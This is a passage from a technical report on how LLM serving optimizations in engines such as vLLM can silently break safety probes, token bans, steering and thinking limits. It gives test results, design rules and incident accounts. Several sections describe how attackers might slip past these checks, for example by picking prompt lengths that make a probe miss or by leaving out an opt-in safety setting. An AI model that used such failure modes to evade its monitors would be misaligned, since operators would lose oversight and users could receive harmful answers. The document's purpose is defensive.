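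In another test, they asked for answers of one or two sentences, so that many would end before the check at token 64. Across 5,704 requests, the record marked exactly the answers that ended too early. These are strong results for detecting missing observations, but the researchers chose the faults themselves. The record would not show that quantizing the model had made a probe less accurate if the probe still received fresh activations on every step.

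The effectiveness of the two probe policies was measured separately, on Qwen3-4B. The policy that checks after every token acts at a median of 14 tokens, usually much sooner than the one that checks at token 64. StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak are further sets of harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Measure (%) | No enforcement | One check at token 64 | Check after every token |
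|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 39.4 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | 6.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 43.2 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 0.8 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The single check also cut harmful answers from 36.2% to 2.2% on HarmBench prompts whose topics had played no part in development. The measured amount of remaining harm depends on the judge, though. HarmBench's own classifier rated 50.1% of answers harmful without enforcement and 8.4% with it. The false-refusal rates are also imprecise because XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so the rise from 0.8% to 3.1% means about eight refusals instead of two.

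### What LMSM does not cover

LMSM supports only vLLM 0.19. It does not support speculative decoding, and it can't run models split across several GPUs, which rules out the largest models. The effectiveness tests used models of about 4 billion parameters. All the tests used single questions, but in conversations and agent tasks, harmful instructions can arrive in earlier messages or tool output.

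The design also requires the operator, the engine and the installed components to be trustworthy. It ensures that a probe's verdict takes effect, but an attacker may still find wording that the probe scores as harmless. Zhang and colleagues did not test attacks adapted to a particular probe.

Adding speculative decoding would require a way to undo updates for rejected tokens, which could be modeled on Marples and Magill's saved states. Suppose a probe's scores add up to 12 over eight tokens, an average of 1.5. The next pass scores five drafted tokens 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9, and the engine keeps only the first two. The correct average is $14/10 = 1.4$. Including the rejected tokens would raise it to $41/13 \approx 3.2$, and the system might block a harmless answer. The code should save the total before the pass and afterwards add only the scores of accepted tokens.

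### Six rules

The failures in earlier sections and LMSM's design support six general rules.

*Safety features should change the distribution that the verifier uses.* Speculative decoding reproduces whatever target probabilities it receives, so a token ban or a steering vector has to act before the engine checks the drafted tokens. The same change must apply to every other token the engine chooses, including replacements for rejected drafts, bonus tokens and the first token on a separate prefill machine. Watermarks also depend on how the engine makes the random draw, so changing the distribution is not enough for them.

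A safety feature should store the state it keeps for each request under that request's identifier, which stays the same until the request ends. An optimization may change a request's batch row number or token count without notice, so neither is a reliable key. The code also has to create empty state when a request arrives.

*Each cache's key should include every intervention setting that changes what the cache stores.* The prefix cache's key should therefore include steering settings but not a probe's threshold, because changing the threshold leaves the stored data valid. Following this rule uses more cache space. An operator with three steering vectors at four strengths could need 12 cached copies of the same system prompt.

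*A serving system should declare its required safety checks.* Without this list, it can't distinguish a request that passed the checks from one that was never checked. The list also lets the engine reject unsuitable settings at start-up, when no user is waiting. It should specify when each check must run, since otherwise a probe that runs only during prefill would seem to satisfy a policy meant to cover the generated answer.

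Proof that a safety feature ran has to come from the execution itself, as LMSM's step numbers do. A configuration file shows only what the operator intended, and a score can be left over from another step. Planted prompts complement the step numbers because they can also reveal a probe that runs every time but reads the wrong layer.

The system should *fail closed*, which means withholding the answer if the proof is missing. Without this rule, the first five make the log of harmful answers more accurate but don't stop those answers from reaching users. This rule has the biggest downside, because it turns software faults into refusals.

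### Why refusals combine easily

Every rule in LMSM can refuse a request or stop an answer, but it can't approve an answer that another rule has refused. Let $A_i$ be the set of answers that rule $i$ would release. With $n$ rules active, the service releases only

$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n,$$

the answers that every rule accepts. The order of the rules makes no difference, and adding a rule can only make this set smaller. Operators can therefore combine refusal rules from different teams without working out a precedence between them.

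Combined safety checks can't refuse a larger share of harmless requests than the sum of the shares each check refuses alone. Zhang and colleagues measured this by combining their single-check probe policy with Llama Guard 3, a separate model that reads the finished answer. They used a third model, WildGuard, to judge the results so that Llama Guard would not evaluate itself.

| Defense | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Added time |
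|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| Probe policy | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

The two defenses together refused 3.3% of harmless requests, less than the 4.2% sum of their separate rates, because both refused some of the same requests. Running both took little longer than running Llama Guard alone, because Llama Guard only had to process a short fixed refusal whenever the probe policy had stopped an answer.

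Rules that only refuse are also easier to test together. For a policy with six rules, Zhang and colleagues generated answers once with enforcement off and recorded the scores. From that run they could work out which answers any of the 64 combinations of rules would have released. Their prediction for all six rules was within a percentage point of the deployed policy's results.

The calculation works only if the rules don't change the model's text or activations before they stop the answer. Bredereke (2004) observes in *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements* that most telephone features both restrict and add behavior. Call forwarding, for example, stops one phone from ringing and makes another ring instead. Call screening only refuses calls, but it failed when combined with forwarding. Refusal rules are therefore safe to combine with one another,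 but not necessarily with a measure that changes the text or activations they check.

### Why steering does not

Steering is such a measure. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could hide the evidence a refusal rule relies on. They offer this as an argument and did not test it, but the arithmetic of a simple probe shows how it could happen. If steering adds a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ to the activations $h$, a probe with weights $w$ that reads them afterwards computes

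$$w^{\top}(h+\alpha v) = w^{\top}h + \alpha\,w^{\top}v.$$

Suppose the probe's threshold is 1.5, and a harmful request scores 2.0 without steering. If steering lowers the score by 0.8, the request scores 1.2 and the probe misses it. If steering instead raises scores by 0.8, a harmless request that scored 1.0 rises to 1.8, and the system refuses it. Either error can occur even if the probe and the steering vector each passed every test alone.

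A probe can read the activations just before the engine adds the steering vector. Its input then matches its training data, and steering can't lower its score for a given text. But the probe may then block a request that the steered model would have answered safely. The right order for the probe and steering depends on whether the operator wants to evaluate the user's request or the model's behavior after steering.

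The problem can be worse if the probe also turns steering on and off. With the numbers above, the unsteered score of 2.0 turns steering on for the next token. The steered score of 1.2 then turns it off again, so in this simplified case the engine would steer only every second token. The engine can avoid this loop by reading the probe before it adds the steering vector.

If the probe must read the same layer after steering, the operator can subtract $\alpha\,w^{\top}v$ from its score, provided the code has access to the strength used for each request. At later layers the effect is no longer a simple addition, so the operator has to retrain the probe or set a new threshold with steering on. An output guard avoids this problem because it reads only the text, not the activations. Two steering vectors also need to be tested together. Their order doesn't matter when both are added at the same layer,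 but strengths that worked separately may be too much in combination.

Two token bans combine as easily as two refusals, because each only removes options. But a ban changes the text that a probe later scores, and combining a ban with a strict grammar can leave no permitted token. In that case, the engine should stop generating instead of lifting the ban.

### The price in refusals and outages

Even a correctly working policy can intervene in many ordinary users' requests. At a million such requests a day, the single-check policy's 2.2% intervention rate would mean 22,000 interventions, while the 0.05% rate in Anthropic's shadow test would mean 500. The two rates come from different traffic, but an operator would probably have to raise LMSM's thresholds or send flagged requests to a second check before using it at that scale.

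Failing closed adds refusals that have nothing to do with what the user asked. Suppose checks fail on 0.1% of those million requests, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The system would then refuse 1,000 requests a day to keep an average of one harmful request from getting through unchecked, which doesn't seem worthwhile on these numbers.

Releasing unchecked answers is riskier if an attacker can cause the failure. If a certain prompt length makes the probe miss its input, for example, people with harmful requests will use that length, and most of the unchecked requests could then be harmful. Users partly control prompt lengths, repeated prefixes and bursts of traffic. An operator usually can't tell in advance which faults an attacker could trigger, so failing closed is the safer default for serious harms. For a minor rule, such as one about tone, releasing the answer and logging the failure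 may be reasonable.

Short answers need a separate rule. If the policy refuses every answer that ends before token 64, users can't get a one-sentence reply. If it releases them all, an attacker can ask for harmful information in short pieces. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking short answers after every token, but in their tests that policy refused 5.2% of XSTest prompts. An operator could instead run one extra check when a short answer ends, with a threshold chosen for short texts.

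Holding the answer also makes users wait. LMSM's current gate shows nothing until the answer is complete, which takes ten seconds for a 500-token answer at 20 milliseconds per token. The design would allow a gate that opens after the check at token 64, which would cut the wait to about 1.3 seconds. The remaining text would go out unchecked unless the policy had further checks, each of which would add a shorter wait.

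Operators can reduce refusals by rerunning failed requests on a small group of machines in eager mode with prefix caching off, where a simple hook works. At the throughput measured for such hooks, rerunning 1% of traffic would need roughly 2 to 3% more GPUs. This small group could not handle the load if an upgrade removed the capture everywhere, because every request would fail at once. Upgrading a few machines first limits that risk. If the new version lacks the capture, those machines will not start, and the rest will continue to serve users with the old version.

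## Who checks the combination: engine makers, laboratories and hosts

In most of the failures described so far, each piece of code works as intended. The developers often work in different teams or companies and test only their own code. Unless someone is responsible for testing the pieces together, customers may be the first to run the combination.

### What each group can test

The division of labor varies, and in a small company one person may do several of these jobs.

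| Group | What it can easily test | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of an open-source engine | Speed, output quality and features in the public code | Other companies' private probes and thresholds |
| Performance engineers | Throughput, waiting times and standard benchmarks | Knowledge of what each safety measure assumes |
| Safety team | Refusals, probes and steering on a research copy of the model | Notice that the production settings have changed |
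| Outside host of an open model | Its own hardware, engine settings and quantized file | The original laboratory's safety measures and test data |

Incentives make the gaps worse. In March 2026, vLLM introduced a rewritten core, Model Runner V2, that raised throughput by 56% on a very small model chosen to make the gain as visible as possible. As of version 0.18.0, the new core did not support logits processors, which can be used to ban words. An engineer can measure the extra throughput in an afternoon, but that test would not show the loss of a word ban.

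vLLM's developers describe a similar problem within their own project. They write that many earlier changes were "useful in isolation" but made the code harder to reason about, especially once asynchronous scheduling and speculative decoding became central to it.

### When rivals keep their designs secret

Telephone companies faced this problem after deregulation, when features from competing firms had to work on the same calls. *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* assumes a market where companies "cannot or will not exchange information". Off-line analysis is difficult because nobody has all the designs, while a purely on-line method has to settle each conflict during the call. The paper proposes two approaches that combine elements of both. They handle different kinds of interaction, and together they are meant to cover detection and resolution.

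A laboratory could use the same idea while keeping its probe's weights and threshold secret. It would publish only the probe's requirements, for example that it must receive the layer-24 activations for every prompt token before any text leaves the server. Engine developers could then test each release with a dummy probe that has the same requirements, and the live engine could check that it meets them on every request.

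Secrecy is less of an obstacle here than it was for telephone companies, because a safety team can read an open-source engine's code. But the engine's developers can't inspect the team's private probe, so the team has to contact them first.

### How vLLM replaced its logits processors

Operators who wrote their own logits processors for vLLM have had to follow two redesigns:

1. In the original engine, V0, each request could carry its own function for changing the logits.
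2. V1, announced in January 2025, dropped this feature. An early guide called it deprecated while vLLM's developers were still working on the replacement.
3. By version 0.10.1, vLLM had processors that it loaded at start-up and applied to the whole batch. Operators could install them as plug-ins.
4. vLLM later added support for wrapping the old per-request functions, and vLLM removed V0 completely.
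5. Model Runner V2 arrived in March 2026 without logits processors. In vLLM's *v0.29.0*, it became the default for all models, with the older runner kept for features it did not yet support.
6. The current documentation describes a new processor interface for Model Runner V2.

vLLM's guide to V1 gives a sensible reason for the first redesign: V0's developers had added features independently, and the engine had become too complex. But an operator whose safety rule used the old feature had to stay on the old engine, rewrite the rule or go without it.

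The move to processors loaded at start-up also makes it easy to write a rule that users can avoid. In vLLM's example, the processor acts only if the request includes a particular setting. This suits an optional feature, but users could avoid a safety rule written this way by leaving the setting out. A safety rule should apply by default, and only the operator's server should be able to turn it off.

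Settings can also get lost before they reach the processor. Version 0.29.0 began forwarding custom settings from requests made through its Anthropic-style interface, which suggests that earlier versions dropped them. If so, an optional processor could have run for requests made through another interface but not for those made through this one.

According to NVIDIA, TensorRT-LLM can accept a live processor with each request, but vLLM can't. Dynamo offers developers a common interface but needs a separate adapter for each engine, so a host that switches engines also has to retest its processors.

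### A thinking limit that had no effect

Operators limit a reasoning model's thinking tokens mainly to control costs. The engine has to enforce this limit during generation, as it does a word ban.

*thinking_token_budget silently ignored*, a post on vLLM's forum, describes a user's attempt to limit Qwen3.5-9B to 4,096 thinking tokens. Version 0.18.0 had no such setting, so the user put the limit in `extra_args`, a field for custom settings. vLLM ignored it without reporting an error. The user tested the limit with a one-pixel image that needed only about 50 thinking tokens, so it seemed to work. When the user processed 23 real pages, the model wrote about 54,000 characters on one and 37,000 on another without producing valid output.

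Those two answers are weaker evidence than they seem because they contained no thinking markers. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* explains that the count starts at the opening marker, so even a working limit might not have stopped them. The user's list of available settings is better evidence because it included none related to thinking. A forum bot also replied that version 0.18.0 did not enforce the limit. vLLM's later documentation lists `thinking_token_budget` as a separate setting, which fits this account but does not describe version 0.18.0.

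The engine accepted the setting because `extra_args` can hold any name. vLLM's newer example processor reserves every name that begins with `dry_` and rejects requests that use an unknown name with that prefix. A safety processor could do the same, so that a misspelled setting produces an error. This works only if the processor is loaded, which the operator has to check at start-up.

After vLLM added the limit, speculative decoding interfered with it. An unsigned blog post, *Your vLLM thinking budget was doing nothing with MTP on*, describes a bug reported on April 11, 2026. MTP, or multi-token prediction, is a drafting method for speculative decoding. Version 0.19.0 stopped the model at a limit of 50 thinking tokens when MTP was off, but let it write hundreds without warning when MTP was on. vLLM (2026) fixed this in version 0.21.0 on May 15, announcing that speculative decoding "now respects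 reasoning/thinking budgets".

The post's title may exaggerate, since by its own explanation the limit took effect late or not at all. Its proposed test is still useful. The test sets a limit of 50 on a hard problem and fails the release if the model uses more. The problem has to be hard because, with the one-pixel image, the model could stay within the limit even on an engine that ignored it.

### A plug-in that could pass its tests and then fail

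Another vLLM fault depended on how the operator installed the safety code. Operators can name a logits processor on the command line or install it as a plug-in that vLLM finds automatically. YingxuH (2026) explains in a proposed fix, *Include entry-point logits processor plugins in output token…*, that vLLM checked only the command-line processors to see whether any needed the text generated so far.

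If no custom code was loaded from the command line and no request used a repetition penalty, asynchronous scheduling filled the text history with the placeholder −1. A plug-in that banned "Falcon" after "Project" would then read −1 in place of "Project" and allow the phrase. A ban that worked when a developer loaded it from the command line could therefore fail in production as a plug-in, even though its code had not changed. Testing with a repetition penalty would also hide the fault.

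YingxuH submitted the fix on March 26, 2026. A vLLM maintainer approved of it apart from one comment. YingxuH addressed the comment but was still asking on April 11 whether anything else was needed. vLLM runs its full test suite on a contribution only after a reviewer requests it. This saves computing time, but an operator who depends on such a fix may have to apply it before an official release includes it.

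### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

A company that controls both the model and its serving software can also miss a bad combination. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults at Anthropic lowered the quality of Claude's answers. One involved compilation, batch size and an optimization in the code that chooses tokens, though none concerned safety measures.

InfoQ (2025) summarizes Anthropic's postmortem. A routing error affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. A wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some answers from three models. A compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unofficial summary, explains how the compiler fault came to light:

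1. The model computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Parts of the program could then disagree about which token was most likely, and that token sometimes disappeared from the choices.
2. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for tokens that went missing at temperature zero.
3. On August 26, 2025, they released a rewrite of the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.
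4. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, an optimization that quickly finds the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

Removing code exposed this fault, so a team that repeats its tests only when it adds a feature could miss a similar one. The affected code also chooses the first words of a refusal, so a similar fault that removed "I" from the choices might make an answer begin with "Sure" instead of "I cannot", even though the weights and safety training were unchanged.

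Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to the postmortem as quoted by Willison (2025). A model is less likely to recover when a refusal fails, because once it begins to comply it usually continues. User reports did not point to a single cause because Anthropic served Claude on several kinds of hardware and each fault had different symptoms. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident record, announced on September 12, 17 days after the sampling rewrite, that engineers had found the causes and deployed mitigations.

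Anthropic had another set of overlapping quality problems the next spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that they came from three changes to the product around the model, each affecting a different share of users. The model's weights had not changed. According to *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), a developer's blog post, one cause was a caching bug, and another was a single line in the system prompt that lowered an evaluation score by 3%. Tests of the serving engine alone might not have found either problem, so product teams need to take part in testing too.

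### The same model at different hosts

A model's published weights include its trained refusal behavior, but a host has the laboratory's probes and output guards only if the laboratory publishes them and the host installs them. Two hosts can therefore offer a model under the same name with different protection.

Quantization alone could cause a large difference. Kadadekar's tests showed that two formats that use about four bits per weight can affect refusals very differently, so a reader can infer little about refusals from "4-bit" in a host's description.

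Hosts can also use vLLM to turn off thinking by default, even for models that normally think before answering. A laboratory's safety results for the model with thinking on may not apply to that service. Individual requests can override the default, so the host has to test refusals with thinking on and off.

Log probabilities can also mislead customers who build their own monitors. Many interfaces can return these values, which show how likely the model considered each token. By default, vLLM V1 reports them before it applies word bans or temperature. In the earlier example, tokens A, B and X have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After a ban on X, the engine draws A 62.5% of the time and never draws X, but the default report still gives 50% for A and 20% for X. A customer could wrongly conclude that the ban had failed. A monitor that flags answers when the top probability is below 60% would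 flag this one, but would pass it if the host reported the final probabilities.

An engine update can also change what the returned log probabilities mean. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, users traced worse training results to a new definition of "processed" log probabilities. The name stayed the same, but the values now included more of the changes made before sampling.

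A customer can compare hosts by sending each the same harmful and harmless prompts under the same settings. This measures the protection each service provides, but it can't isolate the engine's effect, because one host may have added an output guard. The laboratory could publish test prompts with its own refusal rates and the exact settings it used, and hosts could then publish their results on the same prompts. Customers would need to repeat the comparison when a host changes its configuration. Version 0.21.0 of vLLM added a `system_fingerprint` field to its responses, which could alert customers to such a change if the host keeps the field accurate.

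### One owner for the combination

An operator should make one named person responsible for the whole combination and let that person delay a release. That person needs a current list of the weights, engine version, settings, processors, probe versions and thresholds, but doesn't have to run every test. Any team that can change an item on the list has to tell them before changing it.

| Change | What to test again |
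|---|---|
| New engine version | Whether every safety measure runs, then refusals |
| New quantized file | Refusals, probe thresholds and steering strength |
| New draft model or acceptance rule | Token bans, thinking limits, watermark detection and refusals |
| New cache settings | Prompt probes, and steered and unsteered requests in both orders |
| New system prompt or thinking default | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests |
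| Removal of a workaround | Everything that uses the affected code |

An engine upgrade can change settings that the operator never touched. Version 0.21.0 of vLLM changed the default sampler for top-k and top-p limits, and version 0.29.0 changed the default code for combining results from several GPUs. The owner should therefore compare the settings the engine uses before and after an upgrade, even if the start-up command is the same.

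Formal rules can leave the same gap. If a laboratory's safety framework, a hosting contract or a law requires new tests only for a new model, an optimization that doesn't change the weights will not trigger them. The rule needs to mention serving changes explicitly. Requiring a full evaluation after every code change would be excessive, since version 0.29.0 alone contained 594 commits from 277 contributors. A more practical rule would require a quick check after every update that each safety measure runs, and a larger safety test when the update affects sampling, activations, caches or weights.

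After these tests, the operator can send a small share of traffic to the new configuration. Suppose that share is 1% of a million daily requests, and the safety system escalates and flags requests at the same rates as Anthropic's did in its shadow test. Of those 10,000 requests, the probe would normally escalate about 550, and the whole system would flag about five. If the new configuration made the probe miss a fifth of the cases it should escalate, escalations would fall to about 440, which is easy to notice. Final flags might fall from five to four, which could easily be chance. The operator should therefore watch escalations and compare them with the old configuration's on the same day, because traffic changes from day to day.

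Returning to the old version also needs preparation. vLLM's old and new processor interfaces differ, so a safety rule rewritten for the new one is unlikely to load in the old engine. The operator has to keep the old engine together with the safety code, thresholds and model file that worked with it, and may also have to delete data cached by the new version. With an execution record for each request, the operator can tell which answers the faulty version produced and whether their checks ran.

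### What the checks cost

Staff time is probably most of the cost of a full test. Suppose the owner runs 4,000 harmful prompts at temperature zero on both the old and new configurations, and each answer is 500 tokens long. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per second, generating the 4 million tokens takes about 13 minutes. If 9% of the answers change, as in Kadadekar's test of speculative decoding, reviewers have to compare about 360 pairs of answers. At a minute per pair, two independent reviewers need about 12 hours in total.

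vLLM moved from version 0.18 in late March 2026 to 0.21 in mid-May, or roughly one version every two and a half weeks. An operator who adopted and fully tested every version at that pace would spend about 250 hours a year on review. Skipping some versions would reduce this, as would reserving the full test for updates that affect relevant code.

An undetected failure could do much more harm. If a service that receives 1,000 requests a day like those in HarmBench lost a probe policy as effective as Zhang and colleagues', it would give about 360 more harmful answers a day. If the failure lasted 34 days, as long as the thinking-limit bug took from report to fix, the total would be about 12,000. Real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than HarmBench's, but 250 hours of review seems well worth it for a large service that relies on a probe to prevent serious harm. A small service whose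 only added rule concerns tone could reasonably stop at the quick check.

Waiting for tests can leave security problems unfixed, because engine updates also contain security fixes. For example, version 0.29.0 limited the length of cache salts because very long ones could exhaust the CPU that schedules requests. For an urgent fix, the owner could apply only that change to the current version and run the quick check before release. The larger refusal test could then run while the patched version serves customers.
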